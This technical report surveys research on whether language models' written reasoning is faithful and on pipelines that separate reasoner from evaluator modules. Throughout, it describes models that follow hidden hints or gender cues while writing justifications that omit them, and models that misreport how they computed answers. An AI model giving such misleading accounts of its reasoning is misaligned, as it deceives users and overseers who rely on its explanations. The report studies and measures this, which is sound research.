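# Separating the reasoner from the evaluator in language model pipelines, and testing whether stated reasoning is faithful

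## What faithful reasoning means and what a split pipeline is meant to secure

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) describes two common ways to elicit one. The user can put a few worked examples, with their steps, before the question, or add "Let's think step by step". Asked how many blue golf balls there are if half of 16 balls are golf balls and half of the golf balls are blue, the model writes 16 / 2 = 8 and 8 / 2 = 4 before it answers 4. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write the steps without such a prompt because their developers trained them to.

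The steps a model writes may not cause its answer, because the question is still in its context and it can get the answer directly from that. Plenty of research assumes that the steps do cause the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought. By that count, 21.7% built methods or safety arguments that fail if the chain misrepresents the model's computation.

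One response is a split pipeline, in which one component (the reasoner) writes the reasoning and proposes an answer, and another (the evaluator) judges that reasoning and may revise the answer. Some designs go further and produce the answer only from what the reasoner has written. What the split secures depends on what its builders wanted from the reasoning, and they have used "faithful" to mean several different things.

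### Sound, plausible and faithful

Suppose a model is asked whether the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm is (A) 28 cm, (B) 30 cm or (C) 32 cm, and the prompt includes the line "I think the answer is B." The model picks B because of that hint, then writes a textbook justification. By Pythagoras, the hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. The reasoning is sound because the facts are true and each step follows, and it is plausible because it would convince a reader. It is not faithful, because the hint produced the answer and the justification doesn't mention it.

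If the hint points to C instead, the same model picks C, and its justification follows the same steps until the last line, which reads 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. This reasoning is unsound and as unfaithful as before, though it may still be plausible to a reader who does not redo the sum. If the model had written "I chose C because the user suggested it", the explanation would have been faithful, but it would not have been an argument for C. A model can also be faithful and wrong without a hint, if it actually reaches 32 through an addition error and writes that error down.

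The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations predates chain of thought. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. It illustrates the difference with a system in which one component makes a decision and a separate text generator, trained on sample explanations, supplies the reasons. That system is a split pipeline, but nothing in it ties the reasons to the decision. Splitting a pipeline therefore doesn't secure faithfulness by itself, because faithfulness also depends on which component runs first and what input each one receives. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct, so a reader's approval is weak evidence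 of soundness as well as of faithfulness.

Reading the stated reasoning also isn't enough to tell whether it is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. They rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. In the triangle example, the telling evidence was that the answer changed from B to C when the hint did.

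### Question, reasoning and answer as a causal graph

A diagram can show the question, the reasoning and the answer as three points, with an arrow from one to another wherever changing the first would change the second. Each word a language model writes can depend on everything before it, so the answer may receive an arrow from the reasoning (chain), from the question (common cause), from both (full connection) or from neither (isolation). These names come from *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025).

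To find out which one holds, they used interventions, which deliberately change one part of a process and hold the rest fixed to see what changes downstream. They replaced the model's reasoning with random reasoning while keeping the question. Separately, they kept the reasoning and added a misleading hint to the question, of the form "I think the answer is w", where w is wrong. The last two columns below give the share of cases in which they found each structure, where a case is one model on one set of problems.

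| Structure | What feeds the answer | Replace the reasoning | Add a hint, keep the reasoning | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Reasoning only | Answer changes | Answer stays | 30% | 63% |
| Common cause | Question only | Answer stays | Answer changes | 20% | 3% |
| Full connection | Both | Answer changes | Answer changes | 23% | 30% |
| Isolation | Neither | Answer stays | Answer stays | 27% | 3% |

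In a causal chain, the question shapes the reasoning, which determines the answer. In a common-cause structure, the question produces both the reasoning and the answer, and the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning. An example of the second structure is the model that takes B from the hint and then writes out the Pythagorean theorem as its reasoning.

"Isolation" means that neither the misleading hint nor the random reasoning changed the answer. The name is odd, since any correct answer depends on its question in the ordinary sense. Fu and colleagues take isolation as a sign that the model has memorized the answer, but a model that silently worked the problem out from the question would produce the same results.

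They measure the size of an effect as

ATE = E(Y | do(X)) − E(Y),

the average treatment effect. Here Y is the answer, scored for correctness, and do(X) means that the experimenter set the reasoning X instead of letting the model write it. Dividing by the largest effect possible makes models of different accuracy comparable. An arrow goes into the graph only if the change passes a test of statistical significance at p < 0.01.

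For GPT-4, the structure depended heavily on the task. On three-digit multiplication, random reasoning cut its accuracy from 81.6% to 4.0%, while a misleading hint did not lower it, so the structure was a chain. On nine-digit addition, random reasoning barely changed accuracy (99.8% to 99.4%), but the hint lowered it to 82.6%, so the structure was a common cause. Neither intervention had a significant effect on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. On the same addition problems, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 99.6% to 27.8% with random reasoning and to 97.8% with the hint, so its structure was full connection. These results don't support calling a model faithful or unfaithful in general, even within arithmetic.

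The percentages in the table deserve some caution because they rest on 30 cases for each kind of model, and none of the models is newer than mid-2025. The significance test also compares how many answers flipped from right to wrong with how many flipped the other way, so a small one-sided change can be significant when a larger mixed one is not. For example, random reasoning lowered GPT-4's score on a logic benchmark by about ten correct answers out of 204, which did not count as an arrow, while the hint lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on addition by nine out of 500, which did. A missing arrow means that the test detected no effect, but there may still have been one.

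A more basic gap is that a hint can work *through* the reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem along with the hint that the answer is 4. By tracing the internal computation, the researchers found that the model had worked backwards, writing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. The answer may well depend on this reasoning, but a reader could not learn about the hint from it. An experiment that adds the hint while holding the reasoning fixed cannot detect this influence. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "ignored reasoning", which the answer does not depend on, from "biased reasoning", which is influenced by something it does not mention.

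### Four requirements for a faithful explanation

Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction, meaning a simplified model of the computation that keeps the parts that mattered. This requires more than a causal link from the reasoning to the answer. They break faithfulness down into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness.

Causal relevance applies to individual steps. If negating a step leaves the answer unchanged, the step was not causally relevant. Suppose a model miscalculates the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm as 16 cm, then, without comment, adds 13 cm to the legs and reports a perimeter of 30 cm. A reader who followed the written steps would get 33 cm, so the model's answer did not depend on the step that gave 16.

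Causal dependence requires the conclusion to come from the stated reasoning and not from some other source. If the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy it into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning where the line came from. In that case, the model's careful work on the hypotenuse did not produce its answer.

Completeness requires the stated reasoning to disclose every critical cause of the answer, though it may simplify or omit other internal operations. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers who traced its internal computation found features that acted like a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60") alongside features that did the addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying, but did not mention the lookup.

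Soundness requires the steps to be correct by the standards of the subject, such as logic or law. A model that adds 5, 12 and 13 to get 32, reports exactly that, and answers 32 fails only this requirement. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but shortly afterwards they call all four requirements jointly necessary. The earlier statement is better, because if faithfulness required soundness, no explanation could faithfully report a mistake.

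Some researchers think the worry about unfaithful reasoning is overstated for hard problems, because a model needs the written steps to solve them, which makes the chain part of the computation. GPT-4's performance collapsed on multiplication but hardly changed on addition, which fits this view and its corollary that the steps are optional on easy problems. Barez and colleagues accept the argument within limits and conclude that faithfulness needs to be checked task by task. Even when a model needs the steps, they may leave out part of its reasoning.

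### Three uses of "faithful" in work on split pipelines

*CausalGPT* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduces the CaCo-CoT system of reasoners and evaluators, defines faithful reasoning as reasoning without factual or inferential errors. This is a definition of soundness, and the paper's benchmark evidence measures accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe two other studies that also define faithfulness in terms of correctness. One counts an example as faithful when the process and the answer are both correct, and the other when both are correct or both are incorrect. Neither rule tests what produced the answer, so the justification for B in the triangle example passes both, even though the model wrote it after taking B from the hint.

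*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) uses a stricter definition, calling a system faithful when its underlying computations mirror standard definitions of logical validity. The paper defines a reasoning step as a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s is a selection of statements and i is a statement inferred from them. A reasoning trace consists of a context C, which contains the given statements, and a sequence of steps. The trace is connected if every selected statement either belongs to C or was inferred in an earlier step. It is valid if it is connected and each i follows logically from its s.

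In their example the context holds three facts: a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes, airports have runways, and more pathways usually mean less congestion. The system selects the first two facts and infers that an airport runway is a kind of pathway. It then selects that inference and the third fact, and infers that more runways usually mean less congestion.

This kind of faithfulness depends on how the pipeline is built as well as on the text it produces. The component that draws the inference never sees the question, so it cannot jump to the answer. The component that selects can only point to existing statements, because a selector that could make up facts would remove "the causal aspect of the reasoning trace", according to *Selection-Inference* (2022). The design ensures that the reasoning trace is connected, but the correctness of each inference depends on training, which Creswell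 and Shanahan say makes it more likely but not certain.

In the remaining, causal use of the word, stated reasoning is faithful if it is true to what caused the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues use the word this way, as does *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023). In the latter's pipeline, a language model translates the question into a chain that contains a symbolic language such as Python, and a deterministic solver, such as a Python interpreter, runs the chain to get the answer. The chain explains how the answer was produced because the solver did what the chain specifies. But the pipeline does not guarantee that the chain shows why the language model wrote it. The hint pointing to C could lead the model to write a program that returns 32, and the solver would run it.

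*Logic-LM* (2023) has much the same design but words its guarantee differently, calling the reasoning faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This condition makes sense only if "faithful" also means correct. It is unnecessary in the causal sense, because if the language model misstates the problem, the solver computes the wrong answer from the wrong formulation, but that answer still depends entirely on the written steps.

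### Catching bad reasoning and forcing dependence

A split pipeline can try to catch bad reasoning, which is a matter of soundness, or to force the answer to depend on the reasoning. Reasoning integrity means achieving both, though a design may achieve one without the other.

An evaluator that reads the justification for C has a fair chance of noticing that 5, 12 and 13 do not add up to 32. The justification for B contains no such error, although the reasoner took that answer from the hint too. If the evaluator also sees the question, it can solve the problem itself and ignore the chain. This is a bypass, a route by which information reaches the answer without passing through the written reasoning. The solver pipelines close the route from question to answer, but they catch only errors that stop the program from running.

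Making an answer depend more on the stated reasoning can also lower accuracy. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared chain of thought with factored decomposition, in which the model breaks a question into subquestions and answers each in a separate context that excludes the original question. Over four question-answering tasks, mistakes planted in the reasoning changed the final answer 33.6% of the time with factored decomposition, compared with 9.6% for chain of thought. Biasing features in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 11.3 for chain of thought. Without those features, however, factored decomposition was less accurate, at 81.8% compared with 86.0%.

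They also tried an intermediate version that kept the subquestions and answers but put everything in one context. Its accuracy was 85.6%, nearly that of chain of thought. Planted mistakes changed the answer 28.7% of the time, about three times as often as under chain of thought, so the answer depended more on the written steps. The biasing features lowered accuracy by 16.0 points, more than under ordinary chain of thought. Presumably the bias had entered the subquestions and their answers, which the model wrote with the whole prompt in its context.

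## Limiting what each module can see

One way to close a bypass is to withhold the information that would pass through it. If a module never receives the question, anything it gets right must come from the text it did receive or from what it already knows. The pipelines below differ in what they withhold and from which module, but they all run each module as a separate call to a model or a program. Within a single call, an answer could also draw on internal states that the model stored while reading the question, even if the written reasoning omitted the relevant part of the question.

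### Selecting statements, then inferring from them

The pipeline in *Selection-Inference* is meant for problems that come with a context, a list of statements containing everything needed for the answer. At step t, the selection module reads the context Cₜ and the question, and picks out a few statements, sₜ. The inference module reads only sₜ and writes one new statement, fₜ. The pipeline adds this to the context,

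Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ {fₜ},

and starts the next step. Both modules are the same pretrained language model, prompted with different worked examples.

Suppose the context says that Fiona is red, that Gary is cold, that red people are nice and that nice people are kind. The question is whether Fiona is kind. In the first step, the selection module picks "Fiona is red" and "red people are nice". The inference module receives these two sentences without the question and writes "Fiona is nice". In the second step, the selection module picks "Fiona is nice" and "nice people are kind". The inference module writes "Fiona is kind", and the pipeline returns this last inference as its answer.

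When the model wrote its selections freely, it often made up facts, so it could have passed on "Fiona is kind" as if that statement were in the context. The researchers therefore had the model score each statement in the context by how likely it was to produce that statement next. The pipeline appends the highest-scoring statement to the prompt and repeats the scoring until the selection is full, so it can only select statements that are in the context.

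On ten logical reasoning tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Gopher family scored 58.75% in this pipeline and 41.32% with chain of thought. A Gopher model 40 times larger scored 44.03% with chain of thought. The small model scored only 2.94% when it had to answer directly, but that figure is a poor measure of its reasoning because the scoring required an exact match with the expected wording. The same model scored 57.31% when it only had to rank a list of possible answers, partly because it was more likely to guess right.

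The Gopher models date from 2021 and could barely chain steps. The largest averaged 13.6% above chance on 38 multiple-choice logic tasks. The gain in accuracy may not carry over to later models that chain steps well without help. The restriction on the inference module would still apply, because the prompt imposes it regardless of how capable the model is.

The selection module still reads the question, so it could determine the answer by choosing which facts to pass on. In one of the tasks, the context includes the facts that Brian is a white lion and Greg is a lion, and the question is what color Greg is. The pipeline infers that lions are often white, and then that Greg is white. If the context also mentioned a green lion, the answer would depend on which lion the module selected. *Selection-Inference* presents this as an advantage of the written trace, since a reader can see which lion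 the model relied on. But the trace does not record why the model chose that lion, so it would not show whether a hint in the question, such as "I think Greg is green", had influenced the choice.

### Deciding when to stop and which trace to keep

The first version of the pipeline runs for a fixed number of steps and returns the final inference as the answer. With a limit of three, it would continue past "Fiona is kind" and return whatever it inferred next. Creswell and Shanahan added a module, the halter, that determines when to stop. They also fine-tuned a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each task in the pipeline, using correct reasoning traces from existing datasets. The new selection module outputs only labels such as "sent 3", and ordinary code replaces each label with the statement it refers to.

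For multiple-choice questions, the halter works in two stages. It first reads the question and the latest inference, and outputs only yes or no to indicate whether the question can be answered. If the output is yes, a second prompt gives it the inference and the answer choices, without the question, and it picks the choice that most closely matches the inference. In the airport example, the final inference is that more runways usually mean less congestion, and the matching choice is "increasing the number of runways at the airport". If the halter has not output yes within a set number of steps, the pipeline returns "Unknown".

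Even with this restriction, a model could still sometimes answer without using the reasoning. A list of choices can hint at its own answer. For example, "providing flight information to passengers" is an unlikely remedy for air traffic, whatever the question was. For ProofWriter, a dataset of true-or-false logic problems, the halter reads the question together with the inference. Creswell and Shanahan accept this because the dataset contains the negation of every statement it asks about, so a model that used the question alone would be right only half the time.

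The other addition is a search over traces. The selection module samples its choices, so repeated runs give different traces. A value function, another fine-tuned model, estimates the probability that the latest step of a partial trace is correct. The search generates P candidate first steps and keeps the best B. It then extends each of those in P ways, keeps the best B of the resulting B × P traces, and repeats this until every remaining trace has halted. To train the value function, the researchers took correct traces and made faulty copies by replacing one selected statement with a random one from the context.

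Search raised accuracy on ProofWriter from 78.3% to 88.1%, and on problems that needed five steps from 38.4% to 63.4%. A baseline model that wrote its proof and answer in one pass, with the question in view, scored 65.4%. On a harder set of school science questions with irrelevant statements mixed in, the pipeline scored 72.9%, slightly below the 76.2% scored by a variant that wrote the whole proof at once and used the same kind of halter and search. That variant made up facts in 40% of the problems, while the restricted pipeline made up none.

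The value function receives the question, however, so the search can favor traces that lead toward an answer the question suggests. It can only choose among traces that the other modules have produced, which limits this influence. Creswell and Shanahan also trained each module separately and never rewarded the pipeline for correct final answers. This probably helps, because such a reward could have taught the selection module to steer the reasoning toward a particular answer.

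They tested whether the answers depended on the context by replacing it with one from a different science problem. A right answer could then only come from guesswork or from knowledge stored in the model. Without search, the pipeline's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 9.4%. The accuracy of the baseline that wrote proof and answer together fell from 64.6% to 30.0%, so nearly half its correct answers may not have needed the context.

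In a second test, on ProofWriter, Creswell and Shanahan kept the rules but removed the facts, which should make a valid trace impossible. The baseline lost only 4.3 points. The pipeline lost 48.8 points, ending at 29.5%, and declined to answer 69.7% of the problems. The pipeline's result is better, but if both percentages refer to the same problems, it still answered about 30% of them and got nearly all of those right, which is odd without the facts. Creswell and Shanahan suspect that the rules in this dataset leak the answers to the baseline models, and the rules may leak them to the pipeline too.

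Neither test changes the written steps, so the evidence that the answer depends on each step comes mainly from the design. The steps can also be unsound, because the inference module may draw a nonsensical conclusion from two unrelated statements, and the value function may not filter it out. Both versions of the pipeline also need someone to supply the context, which few real questions include.

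### Handing the last step to a program

An inference module that reads only two statements can still add something it remembers from training. An ordinary program can't do that, which is the appeal of the pipeline that Lyu and colleagues built. A language model, the translator, turns the question into a chain of comments and code, and a solver runs the code. One of their examples asks how many cars are in a parking lot if there are 3 cars and 2 more arrive. The translator writes something like this:

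```
# 1. How many cars are there in the beginning?
#    (independent, support: "there are 3 cars")
cars_start = 3
# 2. How many cars arrive?
#    (independent, support: "2 more cars arrive")
cars_arrive = 2
# 3. How many cars are in the parking lot?
#    (depends on 1 and 2)
answer = cars_start + cars_arrive
```

The solver, here a Python interpreter, runs the three lines of code and returns 5. It never receives the question, and it skips the comments. The last step is therefore faithful in the causal sense, because the code fully accounts for how 3 and 2 became 5. Editing a line of the code changes the answer mechanically, so such an edit tests only the interpreter and not the model.

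Lyu and colleagues also tried the pipeline without a solver, so that OpenAI's Codex, the language model, wrote the reasoning chain and then stated the answer itself. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell by 50.8 points from 72.3%. It also fell by 22.9 points on questions about dates and 19.4 on family relationships, but rose by 2.9 on planning tasks for a kitchen robot. On GSM8K, Codex must often have stated an answer that its own code would not have returned, so a reader who took the code as an explanation of that answer would have been misled.

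The solver usually made the system more accurate than chain of thought. With Codex, it did better on nine of ten benchmarks, including GSM8K, where chain of thought scored 63.3%. The exception was StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, where the system with the solver scored 63.0% and chain of thought scored 72.5%. Part of the reason was the syntax of Datalog, the logic programming language used for this task, which Codex had probably seen little of. Lyu and colleagues add that many StrategyQA questions are hard because they require recalling facts, which a solver does little to help with.

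For questions like these, the translator supplies the facts as well as the code. To answer whether a pear would sink in water, it writes the densities of a pear and of water into the program, and the solver only compares the two numbers. The chain can be wrong even when the answer is right. The researchers asked crowd workers to judge chains that had led to correct answers. The workers rated more than 90% of the chains for math word problems fully correct, but only 66.7% of those for StrategyQA. One chain reached the correct conclusion that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests from the false premise that Pakistan includes Pakistan, Afghanistan and India.

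The guarantee also doesn't cover the comments, which are there for users who can't read code. Once the chain is written, the answer doesn't depend on the comments, so users who read only those don't see the part that determines the answer. In the main experiments, nothing forced the code to agree with the comments. Removing the comments from the prompt barely changed accuracy on three of the four datasets tested, but changed it a great deal on family relationships.

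The larger gap is in the translation, which Lyu and colleagues acknowledge is still opaque. A hint can shape the program, as in the triangle example. If the suggestion "I think it's 6" led the translator to write `cars_arrive = 3`, a reader who compared the code with the question would catch the error but not learn what caused it.

*Logic-LM* has another component that translates the solver's result back into ordinary language, using either a set of rules or a language model. If it uses a language model, the guarantee covers the solver's result but not the sentence the user reads.

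### Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

Many questions come without a list of facts and don't translate well into code. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' factored decomposition uses ordinary language throughout and restricts what the model reads while it works on each part. For example, to determine whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model first writes two sub-questions, one about the date each band formed. It answers each in a new context that contains only that sub-question, giving 1996 and 2004. In the final stage, recomposition, it reads the original question, the sub-questions and their answers, and concludes that The Shins formed first.

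A sub-question may depend on the answer to an earlier one. The model can use a reference as a placeholder for that answer, then rewrite its list of sub-questions with the answer filled in once it is available. It alternates between answering and rewriting until it signals that it has enough information.

If the user adds "I think the answer is No", the remark isn't in the model's context when it answers the sub-question about when The Shins formed, unless the model copied it there. The remark is in context when the model writes the sub-questions and when it combines the sub-answers into a final answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that in this final stage the model can still ignore sub-answers that don't fit its bias, though they expect the effect to be smaller than if the bias had shaped the sub-answers too.

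As the earlier figures showed, planted mistakes changed the answer about three and a half times as often under factored decomposition as under chain of thought. Cutting the reasoning short gave a similar result. The researchers measured how far, on average, the model was from its final answer as they gave it more of its reasoning. The score was 20.5 for factored decomposition and 10.8 for chain of thought, where a higher score means the model needed more of the reasoning to reach the same answer.

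The model can still bypass its stated reasoning at recomposition. Radhakrishnan and colleagues estimate that over two-thirds of the altered reasoning samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer, and conclude that their test understates how much the model relies on its reasoning. But under factored decomposition, only 33.6% of the answers changed. If the two-thirds estimate holds for this method, about half of the errors that should have changed the answer did not, presumably because the model corrected them or answered from the question.

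The resistance to bias they report is an average over two tests with very different results. In the first, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by 9.2 points with factored decomposition and by 21.3 with chain of thought. In the second, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "A". This had little effect on either method. Chain of thought lost 1.2 points, and factored decomposition gained 2.1, which the researchers attributed to noise. The evidence that separate contexts protect against bias therefore comes almost entirely from the first test.

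In a further test, users introduced themselves as holding some opinion and then asked a related question. An unbiased model would disagree with them about half the time. The model disagreed 14.7% of the time with factored decomposition and 4.7% with chain of thought. But it often said openly that it was taking the user's views into account, so the bias was not hidden. Radhakrishnan and colleagues do not count the improvement as a gain in faithfulness. They think it came from badly phrased sub-questions, which failed to pass on information about the user.

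This loss of information probably also lowers the method's accuracy. The researchers found that some sub-questions were impossible to answer without the original question, and the model sometimes asked them again without fixing them. Over the four tasks, factored decomposition scored 2.1 points higher than the same model answering directly after worked examples, while chain of thought scored 6.3 points higher. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, factored decomposition scored 85.7%, compared with 88.0% for answering directly. These results come from one model, an early relative of Claude 1.3, on 1,200 questions. The researchers leave open whether training a model to decompose questions well would reduce the loss of accuracy.

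### Removing what the explanation leaves out

In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) start from an explanation the model has already given and change the question to fit it. They call an explanation "incomplete" if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and "unsound" if it cites a factor that had no influence. This report uses "unsound" differently. Their method, the removal wrapper, deals only with incompleteness.

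The wrapper uses the target model, whose answers are in question, and an auxiliary model that edits text. The auxiliary model first lists the separate pieces of information in the prompt, which the researchers call concepts. In the triangle example, these are the geometry problem and the user's suggestion, "I think the answer is B." The target model then answers B and justifies it with the Pythagorean theorem. The auxiliary model checks which concepts the explanation credits and deletes the suggestion from the prompt because it gets no credit. The target model answers the shortened prompt in a new context, without seeing the original prompt or its first answer, and the wrapper returns this second response.

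The first call returns an answer and an explanation, M(x) = (a, E). The set U(E) contains the concepts that E does not credit. The wrapper deletes U(E) from x to form a reduced question x′, then returns M(x′) = (a′, E′). The second answer cannot draw directly on anything the first explanation left out. The second explanation is complete only if the auxiliary model identified and removed the right concepts and E′ credits the same concepts as E.

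The researchers first tried the wrapper on multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, using two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. Without the wrapper, the models acknowledged the hint in only 22.5% and 12.0% of the cases where it had swayed them. With the wrapper, the rate was 100%, but this follows from the procedure, and the wrapper does not make a model more likely to acknowledge hints. If the explanation doesn't mention the hint, the wrapper deletes the hint, and a deterministic model then gives the answer it would have given without one, so the case no longer counts as one where the hint swayed the model.

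Two other measures are more informative. For the first, the researchers change one concept at a time and record how far the model's answers shift. They then correlate the size of the shift with how often the model credits that concept in its explanations. A correlation of 1 means credit rises exactly in line with influence. On the questions where a hint had changed the answer, the wrapper raised the correlation from 0.274 to 0.873 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.335 to 0.924 for Gemma-4-12B. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised it only to 0.475 and 0.574.

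The second measure, normalized simulatability gain, is based on how well another model can predict the target model's answer to a related question:

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

A negative value means the explanation misled the predictor. The wrapper raised the value from −0.083 to 0.211 for Qwen3.5-9B and from −0.190 to 0.125 for Gemma-4-12B.

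Luo and colleagues then compared the wrapper with modular prompting, their version of factored decomposition, on 100 questions from the BBQ dataset. These questions invite social stereotypes by asking about two people or groups who differ in a trait such as age or religion. The researchers also tested the two methods together, replacing both calls to the target model with modular prompting.

| Measure | Model | Untreated | Modular prompting | Removal | Combined |
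|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.786 | 0.890 |
| Correlation | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| Correlation | Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.717 | 0.819 | 0.801 |
| NSG | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.006 | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.130 |
| NSG | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.054 | 0.093 | 0.041 | 0.180 |
| NSG | Gemma-4-12B | 0.102 | 0.027 | 0.134 | 0.066 |

Removal did better than modular prompting on both measures for Gemma-4-12B and on one measure for Qwen3.5-27B. It did worse in the other three comparisons. The combination did best on both Qwen models. With only 100 questions, the uncertainty ranges for the correlations overlap, so the table doesn't establish which method is better. The effects are also much smaller than in the hint experiment, partly because the untreated models' explanations were already fairly faithful by the first measure.

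The methods differ more clearly in the number of hidden concepts. A concept is hidden if, compared with the other concepts in the same question, it influences the answer much more than the explanations suggest. Removal cut the number of hidden concepts from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 19 to 10 for Gemma-4-12B. Modular prompting did not reduce the number for Qwen3.5-27B, the model for which Luo and colleagues discuss the comparison in detail.

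For Qwen3.5-9B, removal barely changed the count of hidden concepts, which went from 15 to 16. This model was less consistent than the other two about which concepts it credited. On average, two of its explanations for the same question disagreed about a given concept 11.4% of the time, compared with 6.2% for Gemma-4-12B and 7.7% for Qwen3.5-27B. The wrapper therefore deleted different things on different runs, and the resulting variation in the questions created about as many hidden concepts as the deletions removed. The combination reduced the count from 15 to 6.

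These comparisons measure faithfulness, not whether the answers were right, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost when concepts are removed. The loss could be considerable when an omitted fact matters to the answer. Luo and colleagues reason that hidden concepts are often things that should not influence a decision, such as gender in hiring. But a model may also leave out a relevant fact because its explanation is short, and the wrapper would then delete that fact from the question. Deleting one concept can also change the meaning of the remaining text, but the method treats concepts as independent.

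### What the first module still decides

The table lists the bypass that each design closes and the one it leaves open.

| Design | Restricted module | What it cannot see | Bypass closed | Bypass left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and inference | Inference module | The question and all unselected statements | Inferring the answer straight from the question | The selection module reads the question |
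| The same with halter and search | Inference module, and the halter when it picks a choice | The question | Picking a choice to suit the question | The selection module and the value function read the question |
| Translation to a program | Solver | Everything except the code | Using the question or remembered facts in the last step | The translator reads the question and may supply the facts |
| Separate sub-questions | Model answering a sub-question | The original question | A hint in the question influencing a sub-answer | The question is in view when the model writes sub-questions and recomposes |
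| Removal | Target model's second call | Concepts that the first explanation did not credit | Uncredited information reaching the second answer directly | The first call reads everything and determines what remains |

In every row, some module reads the whole question and decides what the restricted module receives. That module can choose an answer first and then write steps that lead to it. Luo and colleagues raise this objection to two of the earlier methods, pointing out that hidden concepts can influence a model's choice of sub-questions and its choice of program.

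An example they take from earlier work by Katie Matton and colleagues shows how this could happen without any false step. GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and had excellent problem-solving skills. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose candidate A, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender. One justified choosing candidate B by her problem-solving skills, and another, after the swap, justified choosing candidate A by her age and experience.

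A split pipeline could reproduce this behavior if gender decided which steps the first module wrote. A selection module could pass on the statement about problem-solving or the one about age. A translator could write a program that scores skills or one that scores experience, and a decomposing model could ask which candidate solves problems better or which has lived longer. The later modules would work correctly from what they received, and the answer would depend on the written steps, but gender would still have decided the outcome.

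The removal wrapper has a subtler version of the same problem. It deletes gender before the second call, but the first prompt still contains it. If gender affects whether the first explanation cites age as a reason, it also affects whether age stays in the reduced question, so it can influence the second answer without appearing in the second prompt. Detecting this requires swapping the genders in the original question and rerunning the whole pipeline. Luo and colleagues reran their pipeline on edited questions to count hidden concepts. This indirect influence may account for some of the 6 that remained for Qwen3.5-27B and the 10 for Gemma-4-12B, although mistakes by the auxiliary model could also explain them.

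## Training the answer to depend on the written reasoning

Restricting a module's inputs doesn't control how it uses the ones it receives. In several of the pipelines above, a module that receives both the question and the reasoning can still answer from the question alone. Instructions have a limited effect, as Luo and colleagues found when they told models to ignore the user's opinion. Other researchers have tried to train models to depend on the written reasoning, which requires some idea of how training leads models to answer without relying on it.

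### How models learn to skip the written step

Language models learn to predict each word of their training text from the words before it (autoregressive training). Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, on two million arithmetic examples. Each has a question, one written step and an answer:

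a × b − c → d − c → o

Here d stands for a × b, and every result is the remainder after division by 97. For example, 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, because −1 + 97 = 96.

In stepwise reasoning, the model works out its answer from the written step alone, while in skip-step reasoning it uses the question and ignores the step. If someone changes the step in the example to 20 − 19, a stepwise model answers 1 and a skip-step model still answers 96. Without such an intervention, the two look the same because both can write a correct chain.

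The researchers then corrupted some of the training data. In some examples they replaced a or b in the question with a random number, and in some they replaced d in the written step. They always kept the answer to the original problem, so the step was the better guide to the answer when the question was corrupted, and the question was the better guide when the step was corrupted.

When the steps had little or no noise, the models reasoned stepwise. Once the noise passed a threshold, they stopped reasoning this way, and replacing d barely affected their answers. The threshold was generally higher than the noise level in the questions, so the models kept using the steps even when the questions were somewhat more reliable than the steps.

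A model that skips the written step would fit noise-free data as well as one that uses it, so fit alone doesn't explain why such data should lead to stepwise reasoning. The proposed explanation is simplicity bias, which means that training tends to find the simpler of two rules that work about equally well. Using the written step to compute d − c takes one operation instead of the two needed to compute a × b − c from the question. When the researchers added a third operation to the question, the models tolerated more noise in the steps before they began to skip them. Swapping the order of question and step in the text showed that complexity, not position, determined which one a model relied on.

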